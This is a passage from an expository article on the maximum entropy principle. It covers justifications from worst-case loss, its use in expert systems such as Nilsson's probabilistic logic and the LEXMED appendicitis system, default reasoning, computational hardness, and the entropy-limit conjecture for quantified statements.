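Landes and Williamson favour maxent because the unrelated proposition does not affect it. However, maxent breaks their rule that every belief must count. To allow it anyway, they let the weights of the other partitions shrink towards zero, so that the answers approach the maxent distribution, and argue that such a limit is neutral enough to be rational. They conclude that maxent is a natural choice, though not the only rational one. The loss argument supports a whole family of distributions, and choosing maxent from that family relies on a condition about irrelevant additions, much like Paris and Vencovská's principle of irrelevant information.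 Anyone not persuaded by that principle has little reason to single out maxent. In *Justifying Objective Bayesianism on Predicate Languages* (2015), Landes and Williamson extend the argument to statements about "all" and "some", and claim that worst-case loss "largely" motivates maxent there.

### From cautious action to belief

A person can also follow the cautious policy without holding the corresponding belief. The commuter might believe only that the chance of rain is between 0.7 and 1, and use 0.7 when a decision requires a single number. Landes and Williamson find this two-step procedure formally equivalent to their own view, though conceptually different. The theorems therefore cannot show that the commuter should *believe* in rain to degree 0.7.

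One response is to reinterpret the loss as inaccuracy, the distance between a belief and the truth. The conditions on a default loss then become claims about what accuracy is, and the conclusion no longer depends on any decisions. Landes and Williamson note that this reading would also remove one way in which maxent is provisional. In the practical version, a reasoner who learns the real loss function should arguably minimise the worst expected loss under that function instead of using maxent.

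But it is not obvious that someone who wants accurate beliefs should use the logarithmic loss. The expected Brier score is also lowest for someone who believes the true probabilities, and minimising its worst case leads to different beliefs about the die. It is also harder to justify focusing on the worst case when the goal is accuracy. A gambler has reason to fear ruin, but a person who wants accurate beliefs might reasonably prefer those that are closer to the truth over most of the range.

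### Safe and untrustworthy predictions

Grünwald interprets the maxent distribution as the best strategy in a particular game, without claiming that it is a good estimate of the true distribution. It may be "wrong yet useful". He compares it to naive Bayes classifiers, which sort items into classes by assuming that an item's features are independent given its class. They often predict the class very well, although the assumption is usually false. Using the same model to predict one feature from another could be disastrous.

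He therefore asks which predictions a maxent distribution can support. Some are certain to be right, because the expected value of a constant plus multiples of the quantities whose averages are known is the same under every permitted distribution. For Jaynes's die, which averages 4.5 spots, a game that pays 2 euros per spot has an expected payout of 9 euros whichever permitted distribution is correct. The expected logarithmic loss of the maxent distribution is also the same under every permitted distribution.

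By contrast, the evidence permits any probability of a six from 0, if the die shows only fours and fives, to 0.7, if it shows only ones and sixes. Maxent gives 0.347. At that probability, a ticket that costs 30 cents and pays 1 euro on a six is slightly profitable on average, but its true expected value could be anything from a loss of 30 cents to a gain of 40. Grünwald counts using maxent this way as an inductive guess. The guess is well defined here because the six faces are the natural states to count equally, but nothing guarantees that it is right.

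Other predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of states. When there is no natural choice, Grünwald recommends giving equal weight to the possible values of the observed quantities and using maxent only for what those values determine. If the forecast and the probability of a late train are both given, the observed quantities are whether it rains and whether the train is late. They determine whether both happen, so 0.42 is an acceptable guess for the probability of both. If only the forecast is given, the observed quantity is whether it rains, which does not determine whether the train is late. The answer of 0.5 for a late train then depends on counting "late" as one possibility instead of two, and Grünwald advises against using maxent for it.

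## Use in expert systems, probabilistic logic and default reasoning

Researchers in artificial intelligence took up maxent in the early 1980s because they needed the kind of guesses that Grünwald later advised caution about. They were building expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to individual cases. A specialist can usually supply dozens or hundreds of probabilities, such as how often an inflamed appendix comes with a very high white blood cell count. But a program that has to answer any question about a case requires a probability for every state. Twenty yes-or-no propositions give about a million states, and no specialist can supply that many probabilities.

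Some early systems avoided the problem by not using probabilities. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, attached a "certainty factor" to each rule and combined the factors with its own formulas, which could produce inconsistent results. Cheeseman's *A Method of Computing Generalized Bayesian Probability Values for Expert Systems* (1983) proposed using the specialist's numbers as constraints and maxent to determine the rest. His *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that the many rival schemes for handling uncertainty in AI were unnecessary because probability was enough.

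### Nilsson's probabilistic logic

Suppose a knowledge base gives the proposition A probability 0.7 and the rule A → B probability 0.9. For the commuter, A could be "it rains" and B "the train is late". In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) worked out what follows from such statements. He interpreted the rule as in ordinary logic, where it is false only when A is true and B is false. That state therefore has probability 0.1. The two states in which A is true have a total probability of 0.7, so the probability that A and B are both true is 0.6.

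| State | A → B | Permitted probability | Maxent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | true | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, not B | false | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, not A | true | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Neither | true | the rest of the 0.3 | 0.15 |

Suppose P(A) = 0.7 and P(A → B) = 0.9, where → is the material conditional. These statements entail only that P(B) lies between 0.6 and 0.9. They don't distinguish between the two states in which A is false, so maxent splits the 0.3 probability of those states equally and gives P(B) = 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. In general, maxent gives P(B) = ½P(A) + P(A → B) − ½.

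Nilsson used Cheeseman's method for finding the maximum-entropy distribution, which makes a state's probability a constant times one factor for each given sentence that is true in that state. In this example, the constant is 0.025, the factor for A is 4 and the factor for A → B is 6. The state where A and B are both true has probability 0.025 × 4 × 6 = 0.6. The state where A is true and B is false has probability 0.025 × 4 = 0.1, because A → B is false there.

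In this example, 0.75 is also the midpoint of the permitted range. Nilsson noted that a second method, which approximates B by a weighted combination of the sentences with known probabilities, gives the same number. McLeish (1988), in *A Note on Probabilistic Logic*, worked out when the two methods agree. Maxent does not always pick the midpoint. It gave 0.42 for rain and a late train together, while the midpoint was 0.45.

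Nilsson thought the range of possible probabilities was itself useful, because a wider range shows that the knowledge base leaves more undetermined. He compared a treatment that good evidence shows works in half of all cases with one about which nothing is known. The first has a probability of 0.5, while the second could have any probability from 0 to 1. Maxent gives 0.5 for both, so a doctor who sees only that number cannot tell them apart.

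However, the ranges soon become too wide to be useful. If a chain starts from a proposition with probability 0.9 and runs through nine rules that each have probability 0.9, the last proposition can have any probability from 0 to 0.9. A program that has to recommend a treatment needs a more definite answer.

Nilsson's reading of "if A, then B" as A → B was also a problem, because A → B is true whenever A is false. If A has probability 0.05, A → B has a probability of at least 0.95, even if A always prevents B. A specialist who gives the rule a probability of 0.9 probably means P(B | A) = 0.9. *Maximum Entropy in Nilsson's Probabilistic Logic* (Kane, 1989) extended the logic to conditional probabilities. These fit the exponential formula because P(B | A) = 0.9 fixes an average. A quantity that equals 0.1 when A and B are both true, −0.9 when A is true and B is false, and 0 otherwise must average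 0. With P(A) = 0.7, maxent then gives P(B) = 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78.

### LEXMED

Two programs from the 1990s, SPIRIT from the University of Hagen and PIT from the Technical University of Munich, took conditional probabilities of this kind as input and maximised entropy numerically. PIT became the inference engine of LEXMED, a system for diagnosing appendicitis that Wolfgang Ertel, Manfred Schramm and the surgeon Walter Rampf developed with a hospital in Weingarten, Germany. Appendicitis is common but hard to recognise. The project's page, Ravensburg-Weingarten University's *LEXMED*, quotes an estimate that about 15 per cent of diagnoses are wrong and lead to unnecessary operations.

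LEXMED's developers had records of 14,646 patients, all of whom had had their appendix removed, so the records contained nothing about people who came in with a stomach ache and went home healthy. The developers extracted about 400 rules from the records, for example that 9 per cent of patients with an inflamed appendix have more than 20,000 white blood cells per microlitre. They added about 100 rules from surgeons and the medical literature, many as ranges of probability. The symptoms and diagnoses can combine in 20,643,840 ways, so the 500 or so rules leave nearly all of the probabilities undetermined, and PIT fills them in by maximising entropy. With the result stored in a compact form, LEXMED answers a query in about a second.

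LEXMED recommends a treatment as well as giving a diagnosis. In one example the probabilities were 0.25 for an inflamed appendix, 0.15 for a perforated one, 0.55 for a negative diagnosis and 0.05 for some other condition. The negative diagnosis is the most probable, but sending home a patient with a 40 per cent chance of appendicitis is dangerous. LEXMED therefore uses a table of the cost of each wrong decision to recommend the treatment with the lowest expected cost.

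The developers tested LEXMED on 185 patients with suspected appendicitis. At one setting of the costs, it detected 88 per cent of the appendicitis cases and correctly ruled it out in 87 per cent of the others. At nearly every setting it did better than the Ohmann score, an established checklist in which a doctor adds up points for symptoms. It also did better than a linear score and a neural network fitted to LEXMED's own patient records.

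This is good evidence that the whole system worked, but weak evidence for maxent. The linear score and the neural network learned only from patients who had had operations, without the surgeons' rules, so the system's advantage could come from those rules. To isolate what maxent contributed, the developers would have had to complete the same 500 rules in some other way and compare the results. They also read the 88 and 87 per cent off a curve they had drawn from the same 185 patients. The hospital began testing a prototype in 1999, but the developers found it very hard to sell the system to German hospitals.

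### Default reasoning

In Nilsson's logic, a new constraint can only shrink the set of permitted distributions, so it never forces anyone to withdraw a conclusion. But everyday reasoning often involves withdrawing conclusions, as when someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then changes their mind on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Default reasoning is the study of how to draw conclusions from rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly".

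Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990), read "birds fly" as the constraint that P(flies | bird) is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tiny number. An earlier system, ε-semantics, accepts a conclusion only if its probability approaches 1 in every permitted distribution as ε shrinks to 0. This test is very safe but very weak. For example, given the rules that birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly, it does not support the conclusion that penguins have wings. Because penguins are flightless birds, the rule that birds fly limits them to a tiny share of all birds, so they could all be wingless without breaking the rule that birds have wings.

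For each ε, Goldszmidt and colleagues considered only the distribution with the greatest entropy. Each rule has a whole-number penalty, and as ε shrinks, the probability of a state becomes roughly proportional to ε to the power c, where c is the total penalty of the rules the state breaks. A rule's penalty is 1 plus the smallest total penalty of other rules that must be broken for that rule to apply and hold. An ordinary flying bird with wings breaks no rules, so "birds fly" and "birds have wings" each have a penalty of 1. A penguin that obeys "penguins do not fly" must break at least one other rule. The one with the smallest penalty is "birds fly", so "penguins do not fly" has a penalty of 2. "Penguins are birds" also has a penalty of 2.

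| Possible penguin | Rules broken | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flightless bird with wings | birds fly | 1 |
| Flightless bird without wings | birds fly, birds have wings | 2 |
| Flying bird with wings | penguins do not fly | 2 |
| Flightless, not a bird | penguins are birds | 2 |

The most probable kind of penguin in the table is a flightless bird with wings. If ε is 0.01, it is roughly 100 times as probable as any other kind. Maxent therefore supports the conclusions that penguins do not fly and that they have wings.

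Judea Pearl's System Z, another method from the same period, reaches the first conclusion but not the second. It scores a state by the most serious rule that the state breaks, so a flightless bird that also lacks wings scores no worse than one that has them. Lukasiewicz writes in *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints* that Goldszmidt and colleagues proposed the maxent method mainly to solve this problem.

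Bacchus and colleagues argue that System Z is too weak because it refuses to apply rules about yellow things to yellow penguins, which are unusual as birds but not as yellow things. They use examples like this to answer a possible defense of System Z, which is that penguins are odd birds, so perhaps nobody should assume that they resemble other birds in any way.

*Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) shows that System W, a later method that does not use entropy, lets us infer that penguins have wings too. The case for maxent is that it also justifies the inference. Bourne and Parsons, in *Extending the Maximum Entropy Approach*, complain that other systems produce the right behaviour with little objective justification. This case is only as strong as the arguments for maxent itself.

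### Two rules or one?

The conclusion about wings also depends on how one writes the rules. Suppose the knowledge base has a single rule, "birds fly and have wings", in place of the two separate ones. A flightless penguin breaks this rule whether or not it has wings, so maxent penalizes both cases equally and gives penguins a probability of about one half of having wings. Yet the two versions are equivalent in ε-semantics, since each follows from the other.

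Adding the combined rule to the two separate ones has the same effect. The combined rule makes the separate ones redundant, and the conclusion about wings disappears, even though the combined rule already followed from them. *Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* requires that a default system not be sensitive to duplicated rules. Maxent meets this requirement for exact copies, because repeating a constraint does not change the set of constraints. It fails a slightly stronger requirement, that adding a rule that already follows from the others should not change the conclusions.

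Goldszmidt and colleagues knew that redundant rules cause problems. Their fast procedure for finding the penalty for breaking each rule works only for "minimal core" sets, in which each rule can be broken without breaking any other. Their example of a set that is not minimal core has the rules that Swedes are civilised, that Swedes are blond, and that Swedes are civilised and blond.

The two versions are different constraints, as a defender of maxent can point out. Two separate rules allow up to ε exceptions each, or 2ε together, while the combined rule allows only ε in total and leaves open how the exceptions divide between flightless and wingless birds. But a person who writes "birds normally fly and have wings" has no such difference in mind. Bourne and Parsons's extension makes the difference explicit by letting each rule have its own strength, but it requires numbers from people who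 chose default rules because they did not have any.

### What the computation costs

Nilsson considered his methods impractical for more than about a dozen sentences, because they work through every state. A modern computer can handle the 4,096 states of twelve propositions instantly, but adding forty more propositions multiplies that number by about a trillion. Paul Snow found exact methods impractical even for moderately large problems in Nilsson's logic, and reduced the number of variables by adding a third truth value, "don't care", that merges states. The difficulty persists in current work. *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) studies how to find explanations for observed probabilities, with a preference for those with higher entropy. It notes that writing them out can take exponentially more space than stating the problem.

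Clever programming probably cannot make these calculations fast in every case. A knowledge base that gives probability 1 to every sentence on a list is consistent only if some state makes all the sentences true. Deciding whether such a state exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and none exists if, as most computer scientists believe, P ≠ NP. Goldszmidt and colleagues' test for whether a set of default rules is consistent has the same difficulty, because it is a series of satisfiability tests. It is fast only for restricted kinds of rules.

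Approximate answers are no easier in the worst case, even if the knowledge base is certain to be consistent. A short construction proves it:

1. Take any list of sentences about the propositions x₁ to xₙ, and add a new proposition z.
2. Let the knowledge base say, with probability 1, that if z is true, then all the sentences on the list are true, and that if z is false, then x₁ to xₙ are all false. The state in which everything is false always fits.
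3. Maxent gives equal probability to every permitted state. There is one with z false, and one with z true for each way of making the whole list true. If there are m such ways, P(z) = m/(m + 1).

P(z) is therefore 0 if the list is unsatisfiable and at least one half if it is satisfiable. A program that could quickly calculate every maxent probability to within 0.2 could also quickly solve the satisfiability problem. Calculating P(z) exactly is even harder, because the exact value also gives m.

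### Constraints as a graph

These results are for the worst case. A typical knowledge base has many propositions, but each rule mentions only two or three of them, and an algorithm that uses this structure can avoid most of the computation.

Williamson illustrates this with an example that reduces to three propositions, here called A, B and C. The evidence is that B has probability 0.9, that A → C is certain, and that "A or B" has probability at least 0.95. Writing out the full maxent distribution takes eight numbers.

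| State | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.3 |
| A, B, not C | 0 |
| A, not B, C | 0.05 |
| A, not B, not C | 0 |
| Not A, B, C | 0.3 |
| Not A, B, not C | 0.3 |
| Not A, not B, C | 0.025 |
| None | 0.025 |

We can find a shorter description by drawing a point for each proposition and connecting two points if their propositions appear in the same constraint. This connects A to B and A to C, but not B to C. Each constraint contributes a factor that depends only on the propositions in it, so a state's probability is the product of a factor for B, a factor for A and B, and a factor for A and C. Once the truth value of A is fixed, this product splits into a part that depends only on B and a part that depends only on C, so B and C are independent given A.

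Five numbers are then enough, namely P(B) = 0.9, P(A | B) = 1/3, P(A | not B) = 1/2, P(C | A) = 1 and P(C | not A) = 1/2. For example, P(A) = 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.35, so P(C) = 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 1/2 = 0.675, which matches the sum from the table.

Williamson calls the result an objective Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a graph with arrows between propositions, together with the probability of each proposition given those with arrows pointing to it. Normally one has to test data for independence to decide which arrows to draw. Here one can work out the graph from the constraints with almost no computation, although finding the five probabilities still requires maximising entropy.

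Going from eight numbers to five is a small saving, but the saving can grow quickly with the number of propositions. If 20 propositions form a chain in which each constraint connects only neighbours, the network needs 39 numbers, while the full table needs more than a million. If every proposition shares a constraint with every other, the graph saves nothing. The arrows have no causal meaning, since the graph shows only which propositions appear together in the evidence.

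### Fitting a model and justifying a belief

Much of the later use of maxent in artificial intelligence rests on its equivalence to fitting log-linear models by maximum likelihood. A log-linear model is a distribution of the form P(s) = exp(Σ λₖfₖ(s))/Z. Statisticians usually choose its multipliers by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make the observed data most probable. If Fₖ is the average of fₖ in the data, then the average log-probability of an observation is Σ λₖFₖ − log Z. Maximising this is the same as minimising log Z − Σ λₖFₖ, which gives the maxent multipliers. So the maxent distribution whose averages match the data is also the log-linear model that fits the data best. Adam Berger, Stephen Della Pietra and Vincent Della Pietra made this duality well known in language processing in 1996.

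Maximum likelihood is a standard method that doesn't appeal to neutrality or ignorance, but its equivalence to maxent is not enough to justify maxent. Maximum likelihood only picks the best member of a given family. Suppose Jaynes's die shows only fours and fives, equally often. The best log-linear model based only on the average is the maxent distribution, which gives an average log-probability of −1.614 nats per toss. A model that gives fours and fives a probability of 0.5 each reaches −0.693. Maximum likelihood excludes this better model because the person who decided to record only the average had already chosen the family, leaving only λ to be fitted to the data.

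*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) describes a line of work that treats maximising entropy as justifying the resulting distribution, and so as a way to extend what one knows. The duality cannot support that view by itself. A statistician can fit a log-linear model, check it on new data and discard it if it predicts badly, without thinking that anyone should believe its probabilities. Someone who knows only the average roll of a die and wants to know how strongly to expect a six needs one of the earlier arguments, from counting, consistency or loss.

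Current language models use the log-linear form without relying on its maximum-entropy justification. In the last step, weights multiply features of the text so far, and an exponential turns the totals into probabilities for the next word. But training sets the features as well as the weights, and developers judge the probabilities by how well they predict text rather than by whether they are neutral.

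### Relational knowledge bases

Expert systems such as LEXMED describe one patient at a time, but many knowledge bases describe individuals and the relations between them, such as who works with whom. *Combining Probabilistic Logic Programming with the Power of Maximum Entropy* (Kern-Isberner and Lukasiewicz, 2002) extends maxent to rules with variables, which apply to any individual.

A rule such as "a bird flies with probability 0.9" can apply to each bird separately or to the average over all birds, and one must choose between these readings before maximising entropy. Suppose there are ten birds and one of them, Tweety, certainly does not fly. Under the first reading, the knowledge base contradicts itself. Under the second, it is consistent, but the other nine birds must fly with certainty to keep the average at 0.9. With 100 birds, the others need a probability of only 0.909. The second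 reading is more workable, but it makes the degree of belief about a bird depend on how many birds there are.

Markov logic networks, a widely used approach, give each rule a weight instead of a probability. The probability of a state rises exponentially with the total weight of the rule instances that are true in it. The weights are hard to interpret because the meaning of each one depends on all the others. In Nilsson's example, the factor of 4 for A would give A a probability of 0.8 on its own, but together with the factor for A → B it gives 0.7.

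*Constrained Multi-Relational Graphons with Maximum Entropy* (2026) therefore goes back to stating probabilities. The user specifies how frequent each pattern of relations should be, and maxent supplies the distribution, with the Lagrange multipliers serving as the weights. The paper studies very large networks using graphons, functions that give the chance of a connection between any two positions in a network. It proves that the graphons with the greatest entropy are step functions, so individuals fall into groups and the chance of a connection between two individuals depends only on their groups. This is progress on the relations for which Grove and colleagues' link between counting worlds and maxent fails, but the result covers only symmetric relations, such as "is married to".

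In answer set programming, rules can permit several models, or complete descriptions of a situation, for the same facts, which leaves a choice about how to handle the models' probability. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) compares two ways to do this. Suppose a fact is true with probability 0.7, and the rules then permit three models, two of which make a query true. If the fact is false, so is the query. The maxent semantics divides the 0.7 equally among the three models, which gives the query a probability of 0.467. The credal semantics takes the highest probability the query could have, which is 0.7.

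Other recent work, like Nilsson's entailment, does not select a single distribution. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) tests a query by adding it to the knowledge base and checking whether the result is still consistent. In its example, war between two people has a probability of at least 0.75 if they are in a love triangle, and the goal is to find the probability of war between Antony and Octavian. *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (2026) likewise assumes an unknown distribution that the knowledge base only partly describes. Satisfiability is a special case of such checks, so a method that always runs fast must either restrict the knowledge bases it accepts or miss some valid conclusions.

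## Extending the method to quantified statements

Many statements contain "all" or "some". For a fixed, finite list of individuals, they can be rewritten without these words. If the commuter's line will run only ten more trains, "every train will be late" is shorthand for "train 1 will be late, and train 2 will be late", and so on up to train 10. The difficulty begins when the list has no end, as with a general law meant to cover any number of cases.

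### No single entropy

Suppose the trains are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. There are now infinitely many complete descriptions, each including infinitely many facts. These descriptions cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. One can still assign a probability to each of the 2ⁿ states of the first n trains.

These finite descriptions are enough if every individual has a name and one accepts a condition named after the logician Haim Gaifman. Under this condition, the probability that some train is late equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n trains is late. The probabilities of the states for every n then determine the probability of every sentence, however many times "all" and "some" occur in it.

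But there is now a separate entropy Hₙ for each n. For the uniform distribution Hₙ is n log 2, which grows without limit, so there is no overall entropy to maximise. Maximising Hₙ for a single n doesn't help, since a distribution that maximises H₁₀ can have any probabilities for train 11.

### Maximal instead of maximum

Williamson solves this by comparing distributions in the long run. P has greater entropy than Q if Hₙ(P) is larger than Hₙ(Q) for every n from some point onwards. This ordering leaves some pairs unranked. If P leaves the odd-numbered trains undecided and makes the rest certain, and Q does the reverse, then Hₙ(P) is larger when n is odd and the two are equal when n is even, so neither has greater entropy.

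For this reason Williamson asks for *maximal* entropy instead of maximum entropy. A distribution is maximal if no other permitted distribution has greater entropy, so it need not have greater entropy than all the others, as a maximum would. Objective Bayesian inductive logic, the system he built on this idea, takes sentences with probabilities or ranges of probability as premises. A conclusion follows if it holds in every maximal distribution that meets the premises. With no premises, the only maximal distribution is the uniform one, which gives each state of the first n individuals probability 1/2ⁿ for every n.

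In Williamson's main example, the only premise is that "everything is U" has probability 0.7. Suppose the objects are trains and U means "late". For any given n, the state in which the first n trains are all late must have probability at least 0.7. To maximise Hₙ, we give it exactly 0.7 and divide the other 0.3 equally among the remaining 2ⁿ − 1 states. But the results for different n are inconsistent. Train 1 is late with probability 0.8 if we maximise H₂ and 0.829 if we maximise H₃.

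A single distribution comes close to all of them. It gives 0.7 to the possibility that every train is late and spreads the remaining 0.3 as the uniform distribution would. The state in which the first n trains are all late then has probability 0.7 + 0.3/2ⁿ, and each other state has 0.3/2ⁿ. For ten trains, its entropy is 0.002 nats below the greatest possible H₁₀, and the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022), in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, prove that a permitted distribution with this property is the only maximal one. The first train is late with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, because it is certain to be late if all trains are and otherwise has a one-half chance.

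If the premise had put the probability of the generalisation between 0.7 and 0.9, the answer would still have been 0.85, because the method takes the lowest permitted value. Without the premise, that value would be 0.

### The Barnett–Paris limit

In 2008 Owen Barnett and Jeff Paris proposed a different method, which treats the premises as statements about only the first n individuals. "All" then becomes a long "and", and "some" a long "or". They find the ordinary maxent distribution for each n, then take the limit of its probabilities as n grows. For the premise about trains, the probability that train 1 is late is 0.7 with one train, 0.8 with two and 0.829 with three, and it approaches 0.85.

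This is easier to calculate than Williamson's method, which requires comparing infinitely many distributions. It can also handle some premises that one cannot simply condition on because they have probability 0 under the uniform distribution. In an example equivalent to one in *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture* (Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson, 2021), the premise is that either person 1 is infected and everybody is vaccinated, or nobody is infected. Among n people, the first alternative leaves open who else is infected, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. The second leaves open who is vaccinated, which gives 2ⁿ. The probability that nobody is infected is therefore 2/3.

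However, the limit does not always exist. Suppose everybody has a boss, the boss of one's boss is also one's boss, and nobody is their own boss. This is possible with infinitely many people, but among finitely many the chain of bosses must eventually return to someone already in it, who would then be their own boss. The reinterpreted premises therefore contradict each other for every n, so there are no probabilities to take the limit of. For some other premises, the finite problems have solutions, but the probabilities do not converge as n grows.

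The premise "somebody likes everybody" causes a stranger failure. Among a very large number n of people, the person who likes everybody is almost certainly not one of the first ten, or even the first million, so the premise has almost no effect on the probabilities for those people. Landes (2020), in *The Entropy-Limit (Conjecture) for Σ2-Premisses*, proved that the limit as n grows is therefore the uniform distribution, which gives the premise probability 0 even though it was assumed to be certain. He concludes that the limit should count as undefined here.

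Williamson's method gives no answer for this premise either, because for every permitted distribution there is another with greater entropy. A distribution that satisfies the premise must give some named people a positive chance of liking everybody. One can always shift this role to people later in the list without lowering Hₙ. An equal mixture of the original distribution and the shifted one then has greater entropy than the original.

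Landes and colleagues regard the shift as a trick, since the names are only labels. They suggest that P should count as having greater entropy than Q only if its entropy stays greater after any reordering of the names that the premises do not mention. But entropy can still be raised in a second way. Suppose each person independently has a chance s of liking everybody. As long as s is positive, however small, somebody among infinitely many people will like everybody. A smaller s gives greater entropy, but s = 0 violates the premise. Landes and colleagues suggest choosing s so small that reducing it further would make no practical difference. Williamson's 2023 survey falls back on entailment in such cases.

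### The entropy-limit conjecture

Williamson conjectured that wherever the limit exists and meets the premises, the two methods agree and the limit is the unique maximal distribution. The table lists what Landes and his colleagues report for premises that are certain, sorted by the quantifiers at the front of the sentence.

| Quantifiers | Example | Maximal distribution | Limit | Conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
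| None | Train 1 is late | Exists | Exists | Proved |
| Only "some" | Somebody likes person 1 | Exists | Exists | Proved |
| Only "all" | Every train is late | Exists if the limit does | Unknown in general | Proved |
| "Some", then "all" | Somebody likes everybody | Sometimes none | May violate the premise | Open |
| "All", then "some" | Everybody likes somebody | Unknown in general | Sometimes none | Open |

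Mathematicians have also proved it for all premises that are held with certainty and contain only one-place predicates, such as "is late". If it holds for a sentence and for its negation, it also holds for a premise that gives the sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which covers the example with 0.7. Another theorem covers cases where the finite solutions approach the limit quickly enough.

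In September 2023 Williamson still called the conjecture one of the central open questions in the field, and no proof or counterexample appears to have been published since. Landes argued that his result about "somebody likes everybody" strengthens the conjecture, because the conjecture now applies to fewer cases and so can fail in fewer. The narrower scope also makes it less informative, since it doesn't cover premises for which neither method works.

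Landes and colleagues think a proof would support the idea of a single correct inductive logic. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had looked for one and ended up with infinitely many, which differ in how strongly a sample affects predictions. A proof would show that Williamson's ordering is not an arbitrary way to handle infinity. But both methods start from the same entropy over the same states, so their agreement would not justify that starting point.

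### Unique answers and decidability

Several conditions guarantee a single maximal distribution. The most general in Williamson's survey is that the permitted set contains a limit in entropy, which is a distribution for which the gap between its Hₙ and the greatest possible Hₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. Nobody knows whether a maximal distribution can exist without a limit in entropy.

If the uniform distribution gives the premises, taken together, a positive probability, then the only maximal distribution is the uniform one conditioned on them. For example, the premise "train 1 is late, or somebody likes everybody" has probability 0.5 under the uniform distribution, and conditioning on it makes it certain that train 1 is late. The second alternative gets probability 0 because it would lower the entropy too much. Certainty about train 1 lowers Hₙ by log 2, or 0.693 nats, however large n is.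 A positive chance that a particular person likes everybody reduces uncertainty about each of that person's infinitely many likes, so it lowers Hₙ by an amount that grows without limit as n increases.

The same idea makes many inferences decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether the conclusion follows. Entailment from quantified premises is not decidable in general, because it includes ordinary logical consequence, which no program can decide for all sentences with two-place relations. In Williamson's logic, a program can first replace each premise with its "support", a sentence without quantifiers. It does this by treating parts that have probability 1 under the uniform distribution as true and parts with probability 0 as false. For example, the premise "B is true, or everything is R", with probability 0.9, becomes "B has probability 0.9". This is how Williamson's earlier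 example was reduced to the three propositions A, B and C.

The method works whenever the supports are consistent with each other, but they can be inconsistent even when the premises are consistent. Suppose "A, or every train is late" and "not A, or every train is late" each have probability 0.9. The supports give both A and not-A probability 0.9, which is impossible. The probability that both premises are true must be at least 0.8, and they are both true only if every train is late. The maximal distribution therefore gives "every train is late" probability 0.8, but the decidability theorem does not cover this case.

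### New predicates and the order of names

Predicates that the premises do not mention should make no difference to the answer. Williamson proves that they don't when the premises are equivalent to a finite set of quantifier-free statements. This result covers only adding predicates to the language. Replacing one predicate with several finer ones is a separate problem.

The order of the names should not matter either, but it can affect which of two distributions has greater entropy. Landes and colleagues construct one distribution that leaves individuals 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on undecided and fixes the others. Its entropies over the first 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 individuals are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the pattern continues. A second distribution has entropies of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.3, 2.8 and so on, which are always lower. After one reordering of the names, the first distribution's entropies become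 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on, and the second's are always higher. The maximal distribution itself does not depend on the order if there is a single premise about a sentence whose probability under the uniform distribution lies strictly between 0 and 1. Whether it can depend on the order for other premises is not fully settled.

### Zero probability for generalisations

Without evidence, the probability that the first ten trains are all late is 1/1024, and for the first twenty it is about one in a million. For all trains it is 0. The probability is also 0 for "all ravens are black" and any other generalisation that a single predicate expresses. Equally oddly, a reasoner with no evidence is certain that some train will be late and that some animal is a unicorn.

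More generally, every sentence that names no individuals has probability 0 or 1 under the uniform distribution. For example, "everybody likes somebody" has probability 1 and "somebody likes everybody" has probability 0. Such sentences still have probability 0 or 1 after one adds any premises whose supports are consistent, so evidence about particular trains never gives "every train is late" a probability between 0 and 1. Conditioning doesn't help either, since a probability of 0 stays 0 no matter how many late trains one observes.

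One reply is that probability 0 does not mean impossibility. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, although the probability of this is 0. That removes the appearance of contradiction, but scientists who accept a general law rely on it rather than merely admitting that it is possible.

Williamson's approach allows a better reply: evidence for a generalisation belongs among the premises. If the evidence warrants believing to degree 0.7 that every train will be late, the reasoner adds that premise, and the logic gives the generalisation probability 0.7. How a finite sample could ever warrant such a premise remains an open question. Williamson uses samples to set probability ranges for the next individuals. Suppose a long run of late trains supports a range from 0.95 to 1 for each later train. Maxent then gives each of them probability 0.95 of being late and treats them as independent,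 so the next hundred are all late with probability 0.006, and the generalisation still has probability 0.

Another option is to give up the uniform starting point. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) studies distributions that satisfy Gaifman's condition and give positive probability to a wide class of sentences that could be true, and proves that they allow learning in the limit. For example, if "every train is late" starts at 0.01 and the other 0.99 is spread uniformly, conditioning on ten late trains raises the probability of the generalisation to 0.91. Such a distribution could replace the uniform one as the reference in minimum relative entropy updating. But neutrality doesn't determine whether to start at 0.01 or 0.001, or which generalisations should get positive probability.

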